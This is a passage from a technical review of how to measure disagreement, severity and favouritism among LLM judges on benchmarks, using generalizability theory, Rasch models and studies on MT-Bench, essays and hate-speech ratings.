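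With only two models, the correction removes all the interaction, whatever its cause, because a straight line can always be drawn through two points. In the two-by-two example at the start, grader A scored the models 8 and 6, and grader B gave both a 6. Their slopes are 2 and 0, and every remainder is zero. The remainders would also be zero if grader A had added two points to model A's score out of favouritism.

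### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Slopes stretch or shrink a grader's scale evenly. The relation between quality and score may also be curved, so that moving from 9 to 10 takes a larger improvement than moving from 6 to 7. An interaction can then depend on the unit of measurement. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, although both are increases of 10 km/h.

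*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) uses an imaginary memory experiment to explain the problem. In the experiment, the share of correct answers fell faster in one condition than in a second. Loftus drew four rising curves that could link the quality of a memory to the share of correct answers. With two of the curves, memory quality also fell faster in the first condition. With the third, it fell equally fast in both, and with the fourth, it fell more slowly in the first. An experimenter who doesn't know the curve can't tell which of these happened.

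The MT-Bench table contains a similar case. The Gemini judge scored Gemini 3 Flash 0.26 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the GPT judge scored it 0.29 points above, so the two gaps are nearly equal in raw points. If we convert each average to a share of the scale's range and take the log-odds, the gaps become 1.18 and 0.19 logits. The Gemini judge's gap is now about six times the GPT judge's because the Gemini judge's scores are close to 10, where the logit scale stretches small differences.

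Loftus shows that the only interactions that survive every order-preserving change of scale are crossovers, in which the order itself reverses. The GPT judge rated GPT-5.2 above Gemini 3 Flash by 0.47 points, while all four other judges rated Gemini 3 Flash higher, by 0.11 to 0.19 points. This is a crossover, so no such change of scale can make the GPT judge agree with the others.

Loftus's definition also covers reversals in the order of the graders. The Claude judge scored Gemini 3 Flash higher than the Qwen judge did (8.68 against 8.02) but scored Qwen 2.5 7B much lower (5.99 against 8.02). Giving each judge its own scale can remove this reversal, but a single change of scale for the whole table can't. An analyst who allows separate scales should therefore count only disagreements about the order of the models as firm evidence.

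### Ceilings

A ceiling is an extreme case of a curved scale, since a grader can't give more than the maximum score however good the output is. Wagenmakers and colleagues treat ceiling and floor effects as one form of a wider problem and warn that misleading interactions can also occur far from either end of the scale.

The Gemini judge gave Gemini 3 Flash an average of 9.88 out of 10, and its slope predicts 9.85. Even a perfect 10 for every answer would have left a remainder of only +0.15, so the actual remainder of +0.03 is weak evidence that the judge does not favour its own model. The GPT judge's predicted score for GPT-5.2 was 8.27, so its remainder could have been as high as +1.73.

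A straight line also describes a judge poorly when scores have a ceiling. The Gemini judge's line would predict a score above the maximum of 10 for a model only slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash. As models improve, more of them reach the top of the scale, where a lenient judge cannot separate them, so the judge's slope falls even though its standards have not changed.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model can produce distortions near the ends of a scale, but they consider it reasonable for their benchmarks because the scores vary little relative to the scale's full range. This argument is weakest for the Gemini judge, whose scores for the three strongest models lie between 9.62 and 9.88.

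### Why standardising can go wrong

A common shortcut is to standardise each grader's scores by subtracting the grader's mean and dividing by the grader's standard deviation, which gives every grader the same spread. In the MT-Bench table, this magnifies noise. The Qwen judge barely distinguished the models, as its five averages have a standard deviation of only 0.06 points. After standardising, its score for Qwen 2.5 7B is 1.1 standard deviations above its mean, while the other judges' scores for that model are 1.6 to 1.8 below theirs, so the Qwen judge appears to disagree sharply with the panel.

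Standardising can also remove real disagreement. If one judge spreads its scores more widely because it catches errors in the weak models' answers that the others miss, equalising the spreads discards that information. Correcting for slopes can do the same, because it treats every difference in spread as a difference in scale use.

A flat slope can mean that a judge compresses its scores or that it can't tell good answers from bad. Comparing the spread of the judge's average scores with the sampling error helps distinguish the two. The Llama judge scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.06 and Qwen 2.5 7B at 8.39, a gap several times larger than the error, so it separates strong models from weak ones within a narrow range. The Qwen judge's averages all lie within 0.15 points of one another, about the margin of error for a single cell, so rescaling its scores can't reveal differences between the models.

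Some disagreement between graders remains after standardising their scores. Anand had five open-weight judges score the same material. On raw scores, judges from different model families disagreed 2.92 times as much as judges from the same family. Standardising reduced the ratio to 2.17, so scale use accounted for part of the difference between families but not most of it.

### Models that estimate a judge's discrimination

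Some recent models of LLM judges estimate the slope together with the judge's other tendencies. Test theorists call this slope "discrimination", a term they first used for how sharply a test question separates strong from weak students.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, apply the idea to pairwise grading. They model the log-odds that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

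discrimination × panel preference + judge's leaning + effects of the grading conditions + noise.

The panel preference is how strongly the judges as a group favour answer A for that item. The leaning is a judge's general tendency towards answer A, and the grading conditions include the order of the answers and the wording of the rubric. To predict a judge's verdict on a new item, the method estimates the panel preference from the other judges only, so the judge's own verdict can't influence the prediction. It also pulls each discrimination towards 1, which limits extreme slopes when data are scarce. Ba and colleagues use the model to flag unreliable majority votes. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the panel was wrong on 34% of all items and on 20% of the half that the method rated safest. They tested the method as a whole, so the result does not show how much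 the discrimination term contributes.

For pointwise scores, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969. The probability that an output of quality θ receives a score of k or higher is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here α is the discrimination and βₖ is a threshold, the quality at which a score of k or higher has a 50% chance. A lenient judge has low thresholds. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the model can also describe a judge that gives the top score freely but rarely uses the bottom half of the scale.

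Choi and colleagues warn against comparing discriminations and thresholds between judges that use different parts of the scale. On a five-point scale, a judge that uses all five scores has four thresholds, while one that gives only 3, 4 and 5 has two, and the data don't show how the second judge would use a 1 or a 2. They instead compare estimates of output quality. For each LLM judge, they take the gap in estimated quality between the outputs it gave its highest score and those it gave its lowest, and divide it by the same gap for human graders.

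## Generalizability theory and the limit of a single grader

The calculations so far describe only the graders in one table. An evaluator who has used a single LLM judge usually wants to know whether another suitable judge would have separated the models in much the same way, and how many judges and items it would take to be confident of that. The evaluator can answer both questions with generalizability theory, which estimates how much models, items and graders vary instead of estimating each grader's effect separately.

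### The variance components

In a crossed design with replicates, a single score is the sum of a grand mean and eight effects. The theory treats each effect as a random draw with mean zero and assumes the effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of a single score is the sum of eight variance components.

| Component | What it describes | What divides it in an average | Disturbs comparisons between models? |
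|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Real differences in quality | Nothing | No, this is the signal |
| Item | Some items are harder | Items | No |
| Grader | Severity | Graders | No |
| Model × item | A model does unusually well on some items | Items | Yes |
| Model × grader | A grader scores some models unusually high | Graders | Yes |
| Item × grader | A grader is unusually strict on some items | Items × graders | No |
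| Model × item × grader | A grader's reaction to one answer | Items × graders | Yes |
| Noise | Differences between replicates | Items × graders × replicates | Yes |

Averaging shrinks a variance component because independent draws partly cancel. Anand tested this for graders by averaging the scores of judges in groups of two or three and treating each group as one judge. The model × grader variance fell almost exactly as the theory predicts, with a median ratio of observed to predicted variance of 1.01.

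*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) describes two kinds of study. A generalizability (G) study estimates variance components from a crossed data set. A decision (D) study uses them to predict how reliable a planned evaluation would be with other numbers of items and graders. In Brennan's invented example of a writing test, the person × prompt component is 0.15 and the person × rater component is 0.04, so adding essay prompts reduces error faster than adding raters.

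### Relative and absolute error

In a crossed design, item difficulty and the item × grader effects cancel in comparisons between models, just as grader severity does. What remains is relative error. With I items, G graders and R replicates, its variance is

V(model × item)/I + V(model × grader)/G + V(model × item × grader)/(I·G) + V(noise)/(I·G·R).

Absolute error is the error in a score taken by itself, for example when an evaluator compares it with a safety threshold. It adds the three effects that cancelled:

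V(item)/I + V(grader)/G + V(item × grader)/(I·G).

The generalizability coefficient is the model variance divided by the sum of the model variance and the relative error variance. The index of dependability uses absolute error variance instead, and it is never higher than the generalizability coefficient. With three prompts and two raters, Brennan's writing test has a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and an index of dependability of 0.68.

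### Estimating the components

The classical method starts from mean squares. A mean square is the sum of squares for an effect divided by its degrees of freedom, and it mixes several components. The expected mean square for the model × grader interaction is

V(noise) + R·V(model × item × grader) + I·R·V(model × grader).

The expected mean square for the three-way interaction consists of the first two terms only. Subtracting it and dividing by I·R therefore leaves V(model × grader). The model component takes more steps, because the mean square for models contains both of its two-way interactions:

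V(model) = [MS(model) − MS(model × item) − MS(model × grader) + MS(model × item × grader)] / (I·G·R).

A table of averages over many items needs only a two-way version. In the five-by-five MT-Bench table from Zhu and colleagues, the sums of squares for models, graders and interaction were 10.0, 8.1 and 5.2, with 4, 4 and 16 degrees of freedom. The mean squares are therefore 2.50, 2.02 and 0.33. The last one estimates the interaction component directly. The expected mean square for models is the interaction component plus five times the model component, because each model's average covers five graders, and the one for graders has the same form. With a third decimal place to limit rounding error, the components are

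V(model) = (2.501 − 0.326)/5 = 0.44

V(grader) = (2.022 − 0.326)/5 = 0.34

V(model × grader) = 0.33.

An interaction variance of 0.33 means a typical interaction is about 0.57 points, the square root of 0.33. Very little of that variance is noise, because each cell averages the scores on 80 questions.

Because these estimates are differences between mean squares, they can be negative. This happens if we keep all five judges but only the three strongest models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mean square is then 0.026 for models and 0.042 for the interaction, so the estimated model variance is −0.003. A true variance can't be negative, so the estimate is best read as meaning that the differences between these three models are no larger than the interaction alone would produce.

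*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) attributes negative variance estimates to sampling error or a wrong model. The usual remedy is to replace them with zero, as Zhu and colleagues do, but this biases the estimates. Anand sets negative components to zero when reporting shares of variance but keeps the raw values when calculating error. Shavelson and Webb consider Bayesian estimation an attractive alternative because it rules out negative variances from the start.

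Most current software uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, adjusting for the averages estimated from the same data. REML can handle missing ratings, which the classical formulas cannot. On Kishore's complete simulated data, the two methods agreed to three decimals, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no variance component by more than 0.001. Missing ratings in real data may have a larger effect, for instance if a judge tends to return an empty reply when an answer is long. Anand used mean squares because they are quick to compute and the study had to refit the model hundreds of times.

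### Why the model has to be the object of measurement

The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. In educational testing it is the student. In an AI evaluation it could be the model, the item or the individual answer. The grader-by-model interaction gets its own term only if the object of measurement is the model.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, instead treated each pair of prompt and response as an item. Three LLM judges decided whether four models' responses to 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate were safe, and 141 of the pairs were usable. Differences between judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and the item × judge interaction contributed 16.7%. That interaction could come from a judge's reaction to a prompt, to a single response,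 or to everything one of the models wrote.

The distinction matters in the D study, where Messing's formula divides the item × judge variance by the number of items as well as the number of judges. This is correct for a judge's reactions to single responses, but a judge's bias towards one model recurs on every item, so adding items does not reduce it. The formula is reasonable for Messing's purpose, which was to estimate the precision of the overall average. An evaluator who used the same projection to compare the four models would overestimate how much additional prompts would improve precision.

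Zhu and colleagues lose sight of the interaction in another way, by fitting a separate decomposition for each model, which merges a judge's severity with its interaction. Their estimates of the judge variance on MT-Bench average 0.53 over the five models. Double-centring splits this into about 0.32 for severity and 0.21 for interaction. (Both are lower than the components above because Zhu and colleagues treat the five judges as the whole panel and not as a sample.)

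### The single-grader ceiling

As the number of items grows, every term of the relative error with I in its denominator approaches zero. Only the model × grader term survives, so with unlimited items the coefficient becomes

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × grader)/G].

For the MT-Bench table this gives 0.57 with one grader, 0.73 with two, 0.80 with three and 0.87 with five. Setting G to 1 gives the single-grader ceiling:

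V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × grader)].

The formula does not include the number of items. A grader that scores one model's writing style favorably will probably keep doing so as items are added, so a longer benchmark only measures that preference more precisely. Even with unlimited items, an evaluator needs c/(1 − c) × V(model × grader)/V(model) graders to reach a target coefficient c. For a target of 0.9 on MT-Bench, that comes to seven graders.

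Absolute scores are even less reliable, because differences in grader severity count as error. With unlimited items, the index of dependability is 0.40 for one grader and 0.77 for five. A model's score from one randomly chosen grader has a standard error of about 0.8 points on the ten-point scale.

The coefficient counts the whole interaction as error, including the part that reflects only how judges use the scale. A judge that exaggerates every gap between models adds to this component even if it keeps the panel's order. Brennan interprets the component more narrowly, as the extent to which raters put people in different orders, though he warns that this description is approximate. In the MT-Bench table, differences in slope account for about 93% of the interaction, so the ceiling of 0.57 mostly reflects how far the judges stretch or compress the gaps between models. Some of this is still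 a loss of information, because the Qwen judge compresses the gaps so much that its ranking is almost arbitrary.

When an evaluation uses only one grader, all of a model's scores contain the same grader-by-model interaction. The analyst counts that interaction as part of the model's quality, so the calculated reliability approaches 1 as items are added, and the analyst cannot see the limit that a single grader places on reliability. Repeated runs of the same grader do not reveal this limit either. In Kishore's simulation, five runs of the same judge and prompt agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the reliability coefficient for a single run was only 0.74 when other prompts and other judges were counted as sources of error.

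The ceiling also varies with the task. Zhu and colleagues ran the same five models and five judges on MindEval, a benchmark of 50 simulated mental health sessions with scores from 1 to 5. The published averages give a model variance of 0.50 and an interaction variance of 0.18, so the ceiling is 0.74.

### Ceilings on four sets of items

Anand measured the ceiling on a much larger scale, with about 350,000 judgments of answers from 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompt configurations). Nine LLM judges scored every answer three times from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. Three of the four item sets were samples from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, all public benchmarks of open-ended requests. Anand built the fourth from the items that best separated systems in a pilot scored by a judge outside the panel.

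Six of the nine judges were current models, three from each of two developers. To see how much the choice of judge matters, Anand added a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of a current judge reached through a different provider. Anand treats the first six as the main panel because few evaluators today would choose the other three.

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (from nine / from six) | Minimum detectable difference, nine judges |
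|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 | 0.63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 | 0.58 |
| Screened items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 | 1.24 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 | 0.71 |

The number of judges needed assumes 30 items and three replicates. With the nine-judge panel, a single judge can't reach 0.8, a conventional standard for reliability, on any item set. With the six current judges, only MT-Bench falls short, by 0.002. Its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true value could be on either side of 0.8. The nine-judge result for Arena-Hard, based on 17 items, is similarly uncertain, and Anand estimates a 41% probability that the true ceiling reaches 0.8.

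Even when a single judge can reach a target reliability, it may need many more items than two judges would. On AlpacaEval 2 with the nine-judge panel, one judge needs 153 items to match the reliability of two judges on 30 items. The number of items needed grows without limit as the target approaches the highest reliability a single judge can reach.

These ceilings apply to pointwise grading with a general rubric. Anand found higher ceilings with MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, and the highest with pairwise grading, where the interaction was very small.

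### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

People who read a leaderboard want to know whether a gap of a given size is real. The difference between two models' scores has twice the relative error variance of one score, if the errors are independent. Anand defines the minimum detectable difference as

1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance).

This is the smallest observed gap that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The name is slightly misleading, because a true difference of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires a factor of about 2.8, which would increase the MT-Bench figure from 0.63 to 0.90.

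More items help only up to a point. With one judge from the nine-judge panel, the MT-Bench figure falls from 0.63 points with 30 items to 0.54 with the full 80. Anand's components imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited items. At each public benchmark's full length, the figures range from 0.41 for AlpacaEval 2 to 0.61 for Arena-Hard.

The screened items separate systems well, but they have the largest minimum detectable difference in points because their scores cover more of the scale. The systems' averages span 2.63 points on the screened items and 1.09 on MT-Bench. Measured in standard deviations between systems, the minimum detectable difference is 1.77 for the screened items and 2.67 for MT-Bench.

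The same formula applied to the averages from Zhu and colleagues gives 1.58 points for one judge and 0.71 for all five, on a scale from 1 to 10. Much of that comes from Qwen 2.5 7B, which the judges disagree about most. If we use only the interaction variance of the three strongest models, the figure for five judges falls to 0.25. The first and third of those models are 0.14 apart, so the table cannot establish their order for judges in general.

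The usual error bars miss this problem because they are computed by resampling the items while keeping the judge fixed. In Anand's data, their margins were 0.34 to 0.49 points, while the minimum detectable differences were 0.58 to 1.24. In Messing's simulations, adding items made 95% intervals of this kind contain the true value less often, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stayed the same.

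### Comparison with published improvements

Anand then looked at 227 papers that used an LLM judge or similar grader to compare systems. Of these, 60 reported a pointwise improvement that Anand could convert to a 0–5 scale. The median improvement in those 60 was 0.28 points, less than half the smallest minimum detectable difference in the table.

Of the 60 papers, 17 used MT-Bench, the only one of their instruments that Anand had measured. The median improvement in those 17 papers was 0.17 points after conversion, and all 17 improvements were below the 0.54 points that apply to 80 questions.

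The 17 improvements may still be real. Anand's threshold applies to the claim that a different judge, drawn from a set that includes a weak and an outdated one, would confirm the result. The threshold is lower for a claim about one named judge, because that judge's interaction is then part of what the score measures. The formula also assumes that the two systems' interactions with a judge are independent. Many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself, and a judge that scores the original's style highly will probably do the same for the modified version. The shared part of the interaction would then cancel, making smaller differences detectable. The comparison does show that improvements of this size need evidence from more than one judge before anyone can claim that they hold for judges in general.

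### The ceiling depends on which judges count

These results depend most on which raters the evaluator decides are admissible before collecting any data. Brennan stresses that this decision is the investigator's to make. One investigator may accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English, and another may want high school teachers. Neither is wrong, but a coefficient for one group is little evidence about the other. Shavelson and Webb point out that this is why the theory uses the term "universe scores" instead of "true scores".

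For LLM judges, the decision has large effects. On MT-Bench, removing the older model from the panel of nine raises the ceiling from 0.600 to 0.649, and restricting the panel to the six current judges raises it to 0.798. The ceiling in the table from Zhu and colleagues is equally sensitive to the choice of judges. Removing Qwen 2.5 7B as a judge raises it from 0.57 to 0.77, whereas removing that model only as an evaluated model leaves the ceiling almost unchanged, at 0.55.

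An evaluator could therefore obtain almost any ceiling by choosing the panel. Anand accepts this and replies that a reliability figure is undetermined unless the set of judges is stated. The formula implies a ceiling for any panel when the interaction variance is above zero, but the ceiling's height and the practical advice depend on the panel. With the six current judges, one judge is enough to meet a standard of 0.8 on Arena-Hard and the screened items.

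Other evidence suggests that a good answer key can make the choice of judge almost irrelevant. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two language models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade all the answers. The rubric included the official answers where they were available. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance, differences between judges for 0.2%, and the interaction between answers and judges for 4.3%. Average reliability was the same with two judges as with six, and Lin concludes that one judge is enough.

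Lin's object of measurement is the answer, so the 95.6% combines differences between models with differences between questions. A ceiling for comparing models would require separating the two. The published averages suggest that the interaction between judge family and answer family was tiny. GPT judges scored the GPT answers 0.012 of full marks below the Claude answers, and Claude judges scored them 0.003 below, a difference of 0.009. Reliability depended on the official answers, which many open-ended evaluations lack. On twelve of the questions, reliability was 0.888 when Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628.

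### Similar models and small samples

A reliability coefficient can be low even when the graders don't disagree much. Lin's six questions without a published rubric had a reliability of 0.466, compared with 0.94 or more for the other groups of questions, yet the judges disagreed about as much on these six as on the other questions with graded scoring levels. Reliability was low because the answers all received nearly the same marks, which left little variance to count as signal.

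Differences between systems can account for less of the score variance when an evaluator compares only the best models. Among ten current frontier models, they made up 2.8% of Anand's score variance on MT-Bench, down from 4.5% for the full set, though they still made up 15.7% on Arena-Hard. More than half of the system variance on MT-Bench came from the prompt configurations rather than the models. With the model alone as the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling drops from 0.600 to 0.404.

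Model variance is also hard to estimate. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory. They show that in a crossed design the component for the object of measurement, here the model, tends to be the least stable, because its estimate includes the sampling errors of all the other components. Its precision depends mainly on the number of models, and adding items or replicates improves it little.

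With only five models, the estimates are very uncertain. By the standard formula, the MT-Bench model variance of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.35. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the ceiling of 0.57 runs from 0.17 to 0.93. The table shows how the calculation works, but an evaluator can't use it to decide whether one judge is adequate.

With Anand's 42 systems and nine judges, the interval for MT-Bench narrows to between 0.46 and 0.72. Anand still prefers the minimum detectable difference as the main result because it doesn't include the model variance, whose interval was wider than the estimate itself. The interval for the minimum detectable difference was about 7% either way. That interval covers sampling error within a given set of judges but not the choice of the set, which a reader has to assess separately.

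### Reliability is not validity

Judges on a panel can agree closely with one another and still disagree with human experts. Anand checked this on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that human experts have also rated. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The judges' agreement with three experts' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (a rank correlation, where 1 means identical order), rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and did not improve over the last four steps in this expansion. The judges recovered between 23% and 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 18.8% by chance, and a larger panel did not increase that share.

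These data cover one quality dimension of an old summarisation task, and error in the experts' ranking limits how high the correlation can go. Even so, the last increases in reliability did not improve the judges' agreement with the experts.

Shared bias is one reason for such a gap, because the theory counts it as real differences between answers. Kishore built a preference for long answers into all three simulated judges, so that each standard deviation of length added 0.23 points to their scores beyond what human raters gave. The coefficient for the full design was still 0.93, and only a comparison with the human scores exposed the bias. The bias also inflated the variance attributed to real differences between answers, which was 1.089 for the judges and 0.871 for the human raters.

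Reliability statistics can also fail to reveal a judge's mistakes. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists with known correct verdicts. The judge got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a point that was missing. Yet a standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The judge's error rates against the correct verdicts clearly showed its leniency, since it accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present.

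## Many-facet Rasch models and Bayesian ordinal models

Fixed-effects models and generalizability theory treat every step on a scoring scale as equally large. Ordinal models drop this assumption. They treat scores as ordered categories and estimate the probability that a grader will choose each one.

### The many-facet formula

Linacre's many-facet Rasch model compares neighbouring scores. It sets the log-odds that a grader gives a score of k instead of k − 1 equal to

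model quality − item difficulty − grader severity − threshold k.

Every term is in logits. Quality is the evaluated model's position on the common scale. A difficult item lowers every model's score. Severity is positive for a harsh grader, but the grader effects in the earlier tables were positive for a lenient one. The threshold is the extra difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k. As in the graded response model, thresholds need not be evenly spaced. Psychometricians call each influence on the score (here the model, the item and the grader) a facet.

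Suppose the possible scores are 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds of −1 and +1. A grader with severity 0.5 scores a model of quality 1.0 on an item of difficulty 0. The log-odds of a 1 rather than a 0 are then 1.5, and the log-odds of a 2 rather than a 1 are −0.5. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the scores 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.12, 0.55 and 0.33, and the expected score is 1.21.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula to AI models. It argues that averaging ordinal scores on leaderboards as if the steps between scores were equal is a modelling error that more data can't fix.

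A program fits the Rasch model by searching for parameter values at which the expected total score of every AI model, item and grader equals its observed total. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, part of the manual for Linacre's program Facets, notes that this requires only the observed scores, so the analyst need not fill in missing ones. The gradings must still link all the graders and AI models, as in any incomplete design.

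Evaluators sometimes use the name "Rasch" for a simpler calculation. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional companionship, reports a two-facet Rasch model, but its formula is the additive fixed-effects model: it sums a model effect, a judge effect and an error in raw score points, without log-odds, thresholds or an interaction term. In a complete table, its estimate of a model's quality depends only on the model's average over the judges. If one judge in a panel of five favours a model, a fifth of that favour remains in the model's estimate.

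### Adding a grader-by-model term

To allow for favouritism, the analyst adds an interaction to the formula:

model quality − item difficulty − grader severity − threshold k + interaction.

Pass/fail grading has only one threshold. If that threshold and the item difficulty are both zero, the probability of a pass is

1 / (1 + exp(−(quality − severity + interaction))).

With a severity of 0.5, an interaction of 0.4 logits has the following effect on two models.

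| Model quality | Chance of a pass without interaction | With interaction | Extra passes per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 9 |
| 4.0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 |

The grader's tilt is equally strong in both rows, but it adds little to the stronger model's score because that model already passes almost everything. In raw scores, the grader would seem to favour the weaker model far more. Raw points measure how much the tilt changes a leaderboard, while logits make tilts comparable between weak and strong models, provided the logistic curve describes the grader well.

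Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation* describes how Facets estimates interactions in two stages. Facets first fits the Rasch model without interactions and fixes the estimates. It then subtracts each expected score from the observed score and sums the differences for each grader-model pair. Dividing that sum by the statistical information in the same scores gives a first approximation to the interaction. For a pass/fail score, the information is p(1 − p), where p is the expected chance of a pass.

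Suppose the grader in the example passes the weaker model on 71 of 100 items. The first stage predicted 62.2 passes, so the remainders add up to 8.8. The information is 0.235 per item, or 23.5 in all, so the estimate is 8.8 / 23.5 = 0.37 logits, close to the exact value of 0.40. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the information, or about 0.21 logits, so even a gap of nine passes in 100 falls just short of significance at the 5% level. For the stronger model, each item provides about an eighth as much information and the standard error is 0.59, so the evaluator would need roughly eight times as many items for the same precision.

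Facets subtracts the interaction instead of adding it, so a positive value in its output means the grader was harsher on that model than expected.

Noise also inflates the spread of these estimates, as it did with fixed effects. In an example from the manual, the estimated interactions have a standard deviation of 0.47 logits and an average standard error of 0.32. Subtracting the square of the standard error from the square of the standard deviation, then taking the square root, gives a true standard deviation of about 0.34 logits. According to Winsteps, even this figure can be too high when a few pairs have extreme scores.

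The two-stage method can underestimate interaction when graders don't all score the same models, because the first stage assumes there is none. If most of a model's scores come from a grader that favours it, the first stage attributes much of that favour to the model's quality, and little is left for the second stage to detect.

An analyst who suspects bias in a particular grader-model pair can add a parameter to capture it and set that parameter to zero for all other pairs. The AI model's estimated quality then depends on its scores from other graders. Alternatively, the analyst can fit the main effects and all two-way interactions in one statistical model, as ACER's *Conquest Tutorial 4 HierarchicalModelling* does for an educational test.

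### Fit statistics and differential rater functioning

Fit statistics show whether a grader's scores vary around the Rasch model's predictions as much as they would if the model were correct. The two most common, infit and outfit, are both about 1 when the data fit the model.

Outfit divides each squared residual by its expected variance and averages the results, so a few surprising scores can dominate it. A fail contributes 33 to the average if the model had a 97% chance of passing, but only 1.6 if it had a 62% chance. Infit divides the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of the expected variances, which gives such surprises less weight. Values well above 1 indicate erratic grading, while values well below 1 indicate scores that are more predictable than the Rasch model predicts, for instance because a grader gives nearly the same score on every criterion.

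These statistics are poor at detecting favouritism. In the pass/fail example, the 0.4-logit interaction would lower the infit for the weaker model's scores only from 1 to about 0.91, a value few analysts would question. Winsteps recommends estimating interactions directly, because random variation can hide a small but systematic bias from fit statistics.

Psychometricians call it differential rater functioning when a grader's severity changes from one group to another. In education, the groups are often kinds of examinee. If the groups are evaluated models, differential rater functioning is grader-by-model interaction. An analyst can add an interaction term for each grader-group pair, or estimate each grader's severity separately in each group and compare the results.

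### Anchoring nine language models to a human scale

In anchoring, the analyst fixes some of the model's parameters at estimates from an earlier analysis, such as one based on human ratings, and estimates only the rest. This measures graders' severity against an outside standard rather than only against each other.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, anchored nine language models to human ratings of hate speech. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults a group or calls for violence. They estimated each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty from the human ratings alone. They used the language models' answers to estimate only the thresholds and each model's severity.

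In this study, a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a less severe rater labels comments as hateful more readily. All nine models were less severe than the median human. On 70 comments with many ratings, the models' severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 3.6 times those of a rater with severity zero.

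Sachdeva and Boudol then added an interaction for each combination of model and question. Of these 90 terms, 30 were significant. The paper doesn't state the cut-off for this count, but a joint test of all 90 gives strong evidence that interactions exist. Every model was more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than its overall severity predicted, and most were less likely to say that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. About 88% of both humans and language models agreed that one comment about violence against disabled people was violent, but 75% of humans and only 11% of the models considered it genocidal.

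The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Of 126 interactions between model and target group, 82 were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted. These results come from 5,990 comments instead of 70, so the larger share of significant terms may reflect greater precision rather than larger effects. The interactions also measure differences from human raters, who may also be biased.

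To test whether question order mattered, Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the ten questions and re-estimated each model's severity. Four models became significantly more severe, which lowered their odds of choosing the more hateful answer by 24% to 46%. A model's severity can therefore change with the prompt.

On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, so some steps up the answer scale were easier than the steps before them. The five answer options therefore did not work as a steadily rising scale. Agreement alone would not have revealed this problem on the violence question, where Krippendorff's alpha between the models was fairly high at 0.758.

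These raters graded text written by people, so the study isn't evidence that language models favour particular AI systems. It does show how to find interactions on the logit scale.

### Essays and summaries

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, found even larger differences in severity. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, on five criteria that add up to 1,000 points. The existing human scores fixed the zero point for severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. This 219-point range corresponds to 2.72 logits. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation did not reveal the differences in severity.

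On four sets of English essays with two trained human raters each, the humans' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the highest and lowest LLM judge averages differed by 15% to 33%.

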